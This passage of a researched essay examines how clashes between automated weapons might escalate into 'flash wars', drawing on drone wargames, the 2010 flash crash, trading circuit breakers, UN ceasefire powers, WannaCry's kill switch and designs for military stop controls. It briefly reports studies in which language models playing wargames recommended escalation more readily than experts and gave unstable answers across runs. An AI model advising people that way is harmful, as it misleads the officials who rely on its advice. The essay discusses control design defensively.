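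It isn't strong evidence about human presidents either. Panda and Reddie argue that models playing wargames produce data about models, while wargames are meant to study human judgment. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise doesn't claim that models' behaviour directly matches that of leaders or states. Direct comparisons between models and people are scarce. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of one, a US–China wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

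The studies matter more for what happens after the first exchange, when a government has hours to decide what to do and may ask a model for options. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that such models already advise human strategists. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found seems the more practical worry, because an official who asks a model only once won't see that another run might have recommended something quite different.

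### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In the games reported in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), human players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. The players were national security professionals facing crises in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Lin-Greenberg explained in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that the games were nearly identical and ran at the same time, except that some players learned that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. He then checked the findings with a survey experiment.

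Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes games with senior military officers in which every team proposed retaliatory strikes after losing a crewed aircraft, but none did after losing a drone. In a real crisis, on 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, at a time of high tension, and no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes this to the fact that nobody was on board. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but there is no way to know what would have happened if the aircraft had carried a pilot.

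The best evidence that a clash between machines would not easily become a war comes from drones. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's description of drones as "new rungs on the escalation ladder," meaning that governments can attack each other's machines without going on to kill each other's people.

Even if shooting down a drone is less likely to lead to war than shooting down a crewed aircraft, using drones may not reduce the overall risk. Drones also make confrontations easier to start, as Lin-Greenberg himself argues, so there may be more of them. To take invented numbers, if drones made shootdowns four times as common and each one a third as likely to lead to war, the overall risk would still rise by a third. RAND's game points to the same trade-off, since it suggested that crewed systems may deter opponents better.

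The other problem is that the players in these games had time to think about their losses. In the strait, the remaining drones returned fire automatically, and the fight soon involved ships with sailors aboard. Restraint over lost machines can stop a local exchange from spreading only if the exchange stays among machines until people take over. Engineers could write some of that restraint into the software, for example by forbidding drones to attack a crewed ship in response to losing another drone.

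### Whether wars start by accident

Scharre takes the danger of a flash war seriously, but he told 80,000 Hours that "there aren't really historical examples of accidental wars". There have been plenty of miscalculations. American forces had close-quarters incidents with Soviet forces throughout the Cold War and have had them with Chinese forces since, but none of these incidents led to war between the countries involved.

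The closest thing to a counterexample may be the Spanish-American War, which Scharre alluded to with the slogan "Remember the Maine!" The USS *Maine*, an American warship, exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898. Many Americans blamed Spain, and by late April the two countries were at war. Many historians now think the explosion was an accident. But American politicians spent the roughly ten weeks in between deciding whether to fight, so at most the war's trigger was accidental.

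Scharre worries that automation could make incidents harder to interpret and de-escalate. He cited Russian drones that had flown into NATO airspace, which he considered a deliberate provocation. If a fault caused a group of autonomous drones to do the same, or to attack something, NATO might not be able to tell whether the act was deliberate. Leaders who suspected an accident could still face public demands for revenge if service members had died.

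The historical record suggests that governments don't go to war merely because somebody fired by mistake. They usually have to want the war, or at least prefer it to backing down. But almost all of this evidence comes from crises in which people had time to hesitate, as the Soviet officer did during the false alarm of 1983. Payne adds that historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, and some of those may have ended well through luck.

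Current wars don't settle how AI systems would behave in a clash with each other. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that the tens of thousands of drones on Ukraine's front were mostly remotely controlled and didn't work together. Getting a target from a satellite image to US Army artillery still took hours, which the Army wanted to cut to minutes. People were setting the pace, even if more drones have gained autonomy since. There is no publicly known case from the Iran war of American and Iranian systems driving each other to escalate before anyone could step in.

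These wars are also a poor test because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting as hard as they can, so an extra exchange between drones changes little. A flash war would matter most between rivals who are armed and close together but still at peace, and no two such rivals have yet faced each other with large automated forces.

### How well each link holds up

Automated weapons have fired at the wrong target, and they will presumably do so more often as armed forces buy more of them, unless reliability improves faster than the numbers grow.

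A runaway local exchange is plausible but barely tested. The growth model's arithmetic is sound, and players in a RAND wargame encountered something like it, but a single game is weak evidence and there is no battlefield case. The language-model studies, despite the attention they get, are hardly relevant to whether such an exchange could happen. Better evidence would come from running realistic defence software from two independent teams against each other, with neither team seeing the other's code.

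The step to a wider war has the most evidence against it. Officials have repeatedly let incidents go, and they seem especially willing to do so when nobody has died. A war that machines start and finish by themselves therefore looks unlikely for now. A local exchange is easier to imagine, one that kills a few hundred sailors in two minutes and leaves two governments to decide how to respond, each unsure whether the other meant it. Stopping the exchange before many people die would make that decision much easier.

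## How exchanges halt trading, and why war has no equivalent

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, the fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling them is a quick way to protect a portfolio of shares against a fall. Prices had been dropping all day and buyers were getting scarce. The program's only rule was to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

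The standard account of what followed is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions. Soon they were mostly trading the contracts with each other. In 14 seconds shortly before the halt, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

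This is a feedback loop like the one between the two booksellers on Amazon, but weaker. With the program's share of trading at 9 percent, the selling could grow by itself only if each contract the program sold led to more than 11 trades within a minute. Even below that level, the loop made Waddell & Reed's program sell more heavily than it would have in a calm market.

No software needed to malfunction for this to happen. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of every account that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. The high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. They and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

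By 2:45:28, buyers' orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard checks whether a cascade of waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. If so, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or withdraw orders, and the market reopens with an auction. When it reopened at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their earlier level.

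Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so the pause was not a human circuit breaker. It probably helped because it gave buyers' orders time to accumulate. Anyone who thought prices had fallen far too low could make money by buying, and many did.

The pause covered only the futures, and some of the strangest share prices came after it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. One trade in Apple went through at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. Somebody who had sold a $40 share for $17 did not get it back, because that price was only 57.5 percent lower.

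### The argument about what caused it

In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the crash. Sarao had been spoofing, or placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give other traders a false impression of buying or selling pressure. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of Sarao's programs accounted for 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini's order book that day. The program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders and had to pay more than $38 million.

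That is not an admission of causing the crash. The program cancelled its orders at 2:40 New York time, a minute or so before the steepest fall began. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the Waddell & Reed sale, in an already nervous market, was enough to explain the fall.

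Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, also point to price gaps between markets. Normally, when the same thing sells at different prices in two markets, traders buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which spreads the pressure of a big sale over many markets. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they found that prices had already drifted apart across markets just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to collapse. Once prices had drifted apart, a big seller had only local buyers to rely on.

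The five-second halt may not have ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The halt may also have been necessary, or its timing may have been a coincidence. The question was still open more than five years later, even with millisecond data.

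The exchange didn't need to know who was to blame before it stopped trading, because its safeguard depends on a price range. A halt between two navies would also have to work without assigning blame, since nobody could establish within two minutes whose drone had started the fight.

### How American exchanges halt trading now

The United States has had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988. Regulators wanted them after Black Monday in October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20 percent in a day. The circuit breakers did not trigger during the flash crash. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the regulators' guide for investors, sets out the current rules. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 percent. The two lower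 thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

Individual shares have had their own circuit breakers since the flash crash. Each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the last five minutes, often 5 or 10 percent on either side. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A share like Accenture could therefore no longer fall to one cent in three minutes.

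The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. On 16 March, the S&P 500 crossed the 7 percent threshold for a halt one second after the market opened. The New York Stock Exchange described the four halts in a filing in the Federal Register (2021). As each halt became likely, staff from the share and futures exchanges and both regulators joined a conference call, which stayed open until trading resumed. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The Chicago futures exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts changed hands. The options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began.

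In the filing, the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, although the exchanges were assessing their own system. The halts didn't reverse the declines, and shares closed more than 7 percent down on three of the four days. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is less convinced that the halts were needed. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold. Lower prices were a reasonable reaction to a pandemic.

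### When halts made things worse

On 24 August 2015, the bands on single shares triggered 1,278 halts, most in exchange-traded funds. Such a fund trades like a share, but its value depends on the shares it owns. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reported that nearly half of the shares inside these funds had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange when the market opened, because safeguards against panic had delayed them. The funds were trading, but nobody could tell what they were worth. About a fifth of all exchange-traded funds lost 20 percent or more before most prices recovered by midday. One financial adviser's clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes.

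The rules then slowed the recovery. After a halt, one exchange, NYSE Arca, let prices move only within narrow limits, so a fund whose price had fallen far too low could not return to a sensible price in one step. This may have caused more halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

China's experience was worse. From 4 January, the first trading day of 2016, its exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed for the day after a 7 percent fall. The first pause came shortly after 1 p.m. that day, and when trading resumed, prices fell straight to the second threshold, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). On 7 January, the breaker shut the market 29 minutes after it opened, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. The regulator then abolished the system, after four days.

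The usual explanation is a "magnet effect". Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever the news, so as a halt comes closer, more of them want to sell while they still can, and their selling brings the halt on. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices were lower overall and became more volatile as they neared the threshold. They found the same pattern in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. Markets probably swing more on bad days even without a breaker, so the data alone wouldn't prove much, but together with the model they make a good case.

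The evidence from China itself conflicts. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to its volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* reports no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 percent thresholds. Both studies had only two days of halts to examine, so neither result can be very firm. Chen's advice to set a threshold that is wide compared with the market's ordinary swings still seems sound, because a tight one will keep triggering on ordinary news.

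### What a working halt depends on

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that military leaders should learn from how financial regulators responded to the flash crash. That is good advice for a military's own systems, but copying the whole arrangement is harder because a trading halt relies on several things that two hostile navies lack.

A halt has to stop all connected activity at the same time. This is easy for the E-mini because all of its trading happens in one place. Shares trade on many exchanges, and the trouble in August 2015 came from halting some instruments while related ones kept trading. The March 2020 halts suggest that trading can be spread across several exchanges if somebody can halt all of them, even if that takes a conference call and one exchange stops a minute late. In the strait, a halt would have to cover ships, drones, aircraft and submarines, and probably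 also cyberattacks on the ships' networks.

A halt also requires someone with authority over everyone involved. Traders accept an exchange's rules in order to trade there, and a regulator can punish them if they cheat. Although Sarao lived in Britain, an American court fined him and banned him from trading for life, with help from the British police. No court has the power to impose a similar ban on a navy.

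A circuit breaker also needs something to measure. Stock traders all see the same S&P 500, and the task force that reviewed the March 2020 halts recommended a backup in case the index became unavailable. Two navies have no shared number like this. Each can count its own launches exactly but has only a rough idea of the other's, and each has reasons to misreport. Even if they trusted a common count, they would have to decide what corresponds to a 7 percent fall. A limit of one or two shots would catch a clash early but would also trigger on many minor incidents, as China's 5 percent threshold did.

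The comparison fails most badly on enforcement. A trade cannot happen unless the exchange's computer matches a buyer with a seller, so the exchange can enforce a halt by stopping the matching, whether or not traders cooperate. A missile doesn't pass through a third party's computer, so an outsider could stop it only by persuading the people who control it or by shooting it down.

The exchange stops everyone at the same instant, so nobody loses by obeying. During the minute in March 2020 when futures were still trading, some people could act while others could not, which was a small financial unfairness. A navy that ceased fire a minute before its opponent could lose a ship. Even if both sides stopped together, crews might well mistake missiles already in flight for a violation.

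Finally, exchanges can undo some of the damage. They cancelled 20,000 trades after the flash crash, so even a late halt helped a lot. In a military clash, everything destroyed before the halt stays destroyed and becomes a reason for revenge.

Markets also have an advantage that doesn't depend on regulators. When prices fall too far, people can get rich by buying, so some traders are always looking for a chance to buy, and their buying can end the crash. Both navies might badly want the shooting to end, but neither captain gains anything by being the first to stand down.

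### What the Security Council can order

The United Nations comes closest to having the authority. All of its members have promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 40 of the UN Charter allows the Council to call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, "to prevent an aggravation of the situation". These measures do not affect either side's rights or claims, so the Council, like the safeguard in Chicago, can call a halt before anybody has decided who is to blame.

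The table compares the Council with the other outsiders that might act as a referee.

| Possible referee | What it can order | A fast example | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | A binding ceasefire | Same day (Kuwait, 1990) | Any member states willing to act |
| International Court of Justice | Binding interim orders, if it has jurisdiction | 18 days for a war (Ukraine, 2022) | The Security Council |
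| Mediator | Nothing | Four days (India and Pakistan, 2025) | The two sides |
| Ceasefire monitors | Nothing | Daily reports, once a ceasefire exists | The two sides |

The Council acted about as quickly as it can when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. It met during the night and adopted a resolution the same day, under Articles 39 and 40, demanding that Iraq withdraw immediately. Iraq ignored the resolution, and a coalition led by the United States had to drive the Iraqi army out by force, finishing at the end of February 1991.

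The Council took much longer with Iran and Iraq, which had been at war for almost seven years when it demanded a ceasefire under the same two articles in July 1987. Iraq was willing to accept, but Iran held out for another year, and the fighting stopped only in August 1988.

The ceasefire of October 1973 shows how hard it is to stop two armies at once. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, and on 22 October the UN Security Council called on all sides to stop within 12 hours. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were arming the two sides, had agreed on the text beforehand. Fighting continued past the deadline, and over the next two days Israeli forces finished surrounding an Egyptian army. The ceasefire held only after two more resolutions and a good deal of American and Soviet pressure. Every hour of delay helped the side that was advancing, much as the last minutes before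 a trading halt help a seller.

All of these resolutions passed, but passage is far from certain. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on binding measures such as those in Article 40. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 11 members voted to tell Russia to stop, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 141 to 5 a few days later to demand that Russia withdraw, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

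China, Russia and the United States have some of the largest programmes for automated weapons, and each can veto any order to halt them. They could also use the veto to protect an ally.

Slowness is the easiest of the Council's problems to fix and probably not the most important. In theory, the Council could pass a standing resolution in advance, ordering any two navies to cease fire as soon as a certain number of shots had been fired. But somebody would still have to count the shots and make the ships obey, and a permanent member that expected to be bound by the order could veto it.

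### Courts, mediators and monitors

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can issue interim orders while a case is pending, sometimes within a day. On the evening of 2 March 1999, Germany asked it to stop the American state of Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the Court issued an order the next day. Arizona still executed him that day. In 2001, the Court ruled that its interim orders are binding, which had been in doubt until then.

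War cases take longer. Ukraine went to the Court two days after the Russian invasion, and on 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia had not attended the hearing and did not stop. When a country disobeys a judgment, the other side can turn to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto action there. The Court also has no power over a country that hasn't accepted its jurisdiction, either generally or under a treaty. Of the Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts it generally. Lawyers for one of the two navies might therefore spend weeks arguing about whether the Court could hear the case.

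Mediators cannot order anyone to stop fighting, but they have a better record with countries that want a way to stop. India and Pakistan fought with missiles, drones and artillery for four days in May 2025. On 10 May, President Trump announced a ceasefire and said that the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked the United States, while India insisted that the two armies had agreed to the ceasefire directly. By India's account, a senior Pakistani officer telephoned an Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m., and they agreed to cease fire at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held.

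Even after both armies had agreed to stop, they allowed themselves 85 minutes to do it. That is quick for an army that has to get word to thousands of soldiers, but it is more than 40 times as long as the whole clash in the strait.

A mediator would be far more useful the day after the clash. In October 1904, Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, killing fishermen. Many people in Britain wanted war. France helped persuade the two governments to let an international commission investigate. The commission reported the following February, and Russia paid compensation. The commission played no part in ending the shooting, but it gave two angry governments a reason to wait. Governments would need a similar reason after an automated clash.

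Monitors arrive later still, because they need a ceasefire to monitor. They provide a count of violations that comes from neither side, which is part of what the two navies lack. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, sent unarmed civilian monitors to eastern Ukraine in 2014. They recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone. They could publish these figures and talk to commanders, but could do little else. The mission closed in 2022 after Russia refused to extend it.

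Monitors at sea might do better with modern sensors. If both navies allowed a neutral country to track every ship and drone in the strait, its records could at least show who had fired first. But each navy would have to let outsiders see where its forces were, and would worry about who else might get the data.

Civilian AI law does not help either. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law of this kind, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have been discussing rules on autonomous weapons at the UN for years, but those rules would cover what countries may build and use, and would not give anyone the power to stop a fight.

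### The worm that an outsider did stop

In one famous case, somebody with no official power halted an automated attack across the world. On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking the files on computers and demanding a ransom. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. It used a weakness in Windows that the US National Security Agency had exploited until somebody leaked the agency's tool. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to turn patients away.

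Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in the south-west of England, noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered it for about $10, a routine way of counting infected machines, and the outbreak collapsed. He did not yet know that each copy of the worm checked the address before doing any damage and shut itself down if the address answered.

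For a few hours, WannaCry met several of the conditions for a working halt. Every copy checked the same address, so whoever owned that address had authority over all of them. Each copy shut itself down, and the halt took effect almost everywhere at once. But the losses were not reversible, because files the worm had already locked stayed locked. Stopping the worm took about seven hours.

None of this was designed as a safety measure. The worm's creators, whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean, may have added the check to recognise researchers' test machines, which often simulate an answer from any address. They could easily have left it out, or registered the address themselves. Hutchins might not have been available that week. Other hackers soon tried to knock the address offline with floods of traffic, which would have allowed the worm to spread again,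 and new versions appeared within days. Hutchins also had only one side to stop, since no second worm was fighting the first.

A competent military would not repeat the mistake. If an outsider can switch off a weapon, the enemy can probably learn how, so a military has a strong reason never to give a referee that access. The NotPetya worm, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine in June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. It used the same weakness in Windows and caused about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. Researchers searched its code for a similar shutdown address but found none, and could offer only a small file that protected one computer at a time.

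## Stop controls a military can build into its own weapons and orders

Researchers found no off switch in NotPetya because its makers hadn't built one. A military can build one into its own weapons, decide beforehand who may use it and try to keep the enemy from using it. In the strait, this would have let each navy stop its own side of the fighting. Stopping one side can be enough, because an exchange dies out if either side's responses are weak enough.

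For a stop control to work, something has to detect that the weapons are behaving abnormally, a person has to hear about it, that person's order to halt has to reach the weapons, and the weapons have to enter a safe state. Somebody then has to decide whether they may resume. If each of the first four steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the halt would succeed only 81 percent of the time. In battle, the steps wouldn't be independent. Jamming that blocks the order to halt could also block the report that should have prompted it, so a backup that uses the same radio adds little.

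### From the first sign of trouble to a safe weapon

To detect a problem, a military needs to know how a weapon normally behaves and have a measurement that stays accurate when the weapon is wrong. The destroyer's computer in the strait mistook a drone for a missile, and a monitor reading the same radar track would have made the same mistake. A count of the ship's own launches is more reliable because it doesn't depend on identifying the target. Sudden losses and a weapon outside its assigned area are also useful signs. But ten ships could each stay within normal limits while the fleet escalates, so somebody also has to count launches across the fleet.

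The alert has to reach someone on watch who is allowed to stop the weapons. On army firing ranges, anybody who sees a danger can call a cease-fire, but only the person in charge can restart firing. The same arrangement would suit automated weapons, because waiting for an admiral could use up most of the time available. An alert is also useless if the crew has learned from earlier false alarms to ignore it, and even an attentive operator can misread the situation.

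The halt then needs a working link to every weapon, and the sender needs an accurate list of the weapons deployed. If a navy orders 40 drones to halt and the order reaches only 38, the other navy will probably judge the sender's intentions by the two that are still attacking.

The safe state depends on the weapon. A gun can stop firing and a drone can fly to a holding area. A missile in flight can at best turn away or destroy itself, if its designers built in that ability. Switching off a ship's air defence is unsafe while missiles are on their way, so its safe state has to be a narrower permission, such as firing only at fast objects heading for the ship.

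A military must decide in advance what its weapons will do if nobody gives the order to resume. The Chicago exchange reopened automatically after five seconds, but weapons that resumed on a timer could restart the fight while people were still confused. Requiring a human order for all fire would leave a force disarmed if its commander were dead or out of contact. A reasonable compromise is to restore full defensive fire automatically but block attacks on new targets until a person authorizes them.

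### Limits that work without anybody reacting

The table compares the main controls.

| Control | If the enemy jams the link | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | The weapon cannot attack | Too slow against missiles seconds away |
| Limits on area, duration or number of attacks | Still work, though an area limit needs reliable navigation | The weapon may stop while its side still needs it |
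| Authority that expires unless renewed | Attacks end when the current period runs out | The enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming it |
| Automatic hold at a set rate of fire or losses | Still works if each weapon keeps its own count | False halts, which the enemy may provoke |
| Recall | Fails, unless the weapon turns back by itself | Lost missions, and fuel kept for the return |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | Still works | The loss of the weapon |
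| Separate rules for defence and for new targets | Still work | Enemy launchers survive to fire again |

Requiring approval before each attack is the safest of these controls, because a weapon that receives no signal does not attack. It suits planned strikes, where a minute's delay seldom matters. A crew with half a minute to shoot down a missile may not have time for it.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage a weapon can do, however long people take to react. The launcher that fired 12 missiles before its crew could shut it down would have stopped at four if it had needed permission to fire a fifth. In the growing exchange with multipliers of 1.3, a ship that opened with two missiles would reach a limit of ten during its third salvo, about 20 seconds into the fight. But the same limit could get the ship sunk if 20 real missiles were coming.

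Expiring authority has a Cold War precedent. From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers could take off on warning and fly towards the Soviet Union under a procedure called "fail safe", later renamed "positive control". The crews had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, so a crew whose radio failed would have turned back. The same rule could help control a weapon that searches for targets for hours, like the Harpy. If its authority to attack lasted only 15 minutes at a time, its owners could disarm every faulty copy within that time by not renewing that authority.

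Separate rules for defensive fire may be the most useful option in a flash war. Few commanders would agree to return less fire than they receive, but many might agree to shoot down everything that comes at their ships while waiting for a person's approval to attack the ships it came from. Interceptors don't add to the fire the other side receives, so the exchange could shrink without leaving the crew defenceless. In the strait, this rule would have prevented the remaining drones' attack on the destroyer, but not the destroyer's earlier mistaken shot, which was defensive. However, a navy can run out of interceptors before its opponent runs out of missiles, so in a long fight it will want to hit the launchers.

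Governments have already agreed on how often one type of weapon may fail to shut itself off. Amended Protocol II to the UN weapons convention, adopted in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over an area. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, usually by letting a battery run down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the first mechanism only just met its limit, the backup would have to disable 99 percent of the remaining mines.

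China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have all accepted these rules, although they refused to join the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Engineers can test whether a mine meets such a figure, and the mine becomes safer when its battery dies. A similar rule for loitering munitions could limit the share still able to attack an hour after their authority expires.

But tests can overstate reliability. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon's claimed reliability implied that about a dozen would fail. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 failed mines in one sector of Kuwait.

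### Where to set an automatic threshold

Suppose a destroyer's computer counts the ship's launches over 30 seconds and holds fire when the count reaches a threshold. The ship launches an average of four missiles in that time during a genuine attack and ten during a runaway exchange. Both counts vary randomly, following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Genuine attacks are 100 times as common as runaway exchanges. These numbers are invented.

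| Threshold (launches in 30 seconds) | False halts per 100 genuine attacks | Runaway exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 7% |
| 8 | 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 70% |

No threshold keeps both false halts and missed exchanges low. Because runaway exchanges are so rare, nearly seven of every eight halts would be false even at a threshold of 8. The table slightly overstates missed exchanges, since a growing exchange would probably cross a high threshold eventually, but by then the ship would have fired many more missiles.

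The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose every false halt carries a 5 percent chance of a hit on the ship, and every missed runaway exchange leads to three hits. Over 100 genuine attacks and one runaway exchange, the navy should then expect about 1.3 hits with a threshold of 6, 0.9 with 8, 1.4 with 10 and 2.1 with 12, so 8 is the best of the four.

If the hold blocks only attacks on new targets, the ship can keep shooting at incoming missiles. If this lowers the risk from a false halt to 1 percent, the best threshold falls to 6 and the expected hits fall to 0.4. A navy that can make its halts less dangerous can accept many more of them, and this may help it more than a better detector would.

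The calculation assumes that false halts happen by chance. An opponent who learned the threshold could send a wave of cheap decoys to trip it, then attack during the hold. A threshold based on losses has a similar weakness. If a swarm withdraws after losing a fifth of its drones, an opponent who learns this knows how many to shoot down. Keeping the threshold secret helps for a while, but opponents can learn a good deal by probing.

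### When the link goes dead

A drone that loses contact with its operators can continue its mission, return or shut down. Letting it continue keeps it useful under jamming, which is why many drones in Ukraine have terminal guidance. But while it is out of contact, it can't receive an order to halt.

If a drone returns home when it loses its link, a jammer can defeat an attack without destroying anything. The drone also has to find its way back, perhaps without satellite navigation, and the return procedure can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its programmed return, and it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

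Shutting a drone down ends its attack most reliably but usually destroys it, and the wreckage can fall on people. In September 2009, US Air Force operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone that was heading out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed American fighter shot it down. The Air Force evidently preferred losing an expensive aircraft to letting an armed one fly into a neighbouring country. A drone that comes down intact can also give away its technology, as happened in 2011, when Iran put a captured American stealth drone on display.

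A partial solution is to let a disconnected weapon finish an attack on a target a person has already chosen but not pick a new one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required this of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The 2023 version doesn't state the rule, but may still imply it, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers only targets that an operator has selected. An explicit requirement is easier to test.

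An even older rule, in the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, set a time limit. It allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The same principle applies in the strait, although an hour would be far too long there. The jammed drone might have caused no trouble if its lost-link rule had been to lock its weapons and fly away from the other navy's ships.

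The right choice probably differs between peace and war. During a standoff, a navy can accept losing drones to jamming, because starting a war would be far worse. Once it is fighting for its survival, it will want them to keep operating despite jamming. The dangerous moment is the switch from the peacetime setting to the wartime one, which a nervous commander may order too early.

Some drones in Ukraine avoid much of this dilemma by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block. The cable can carry a command to halt as easily as one to steer, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

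### Keeping the enemy away from the switch

An enemy who could forge a halt order could disarm a fleet. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel then working for the US Joint Staff, warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that a cyberattack might disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take control of it. Hall thought such weapons needed fail-safes against this, but an enemy could also attack a fail-safe that accepts commands.

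Weapons therefore have to check that a halt is genuine. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the weapon verifies it. The message also needs a time or serial number. Otherwise the enemy could record a real halt during an exercise and replay it in battle. If every drone carried the same secret key, a single captured drone could expose the whole fleet. Digital signatures reduce that danger because each weapon stores only the information needed to check an order, which can't be used to forge one.

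The check takes a fraction of a second. Managing the keys is harder, because a ship that missed the last change of keys might be unable to halt its own drones, and an allied ship nearby might never have had the keys. A false halt could lose a battle, but a false order to resume could start a war, so a military could accept a halt from many people and still require stronger proof, perhaps from two officers, before any weapon resumes.

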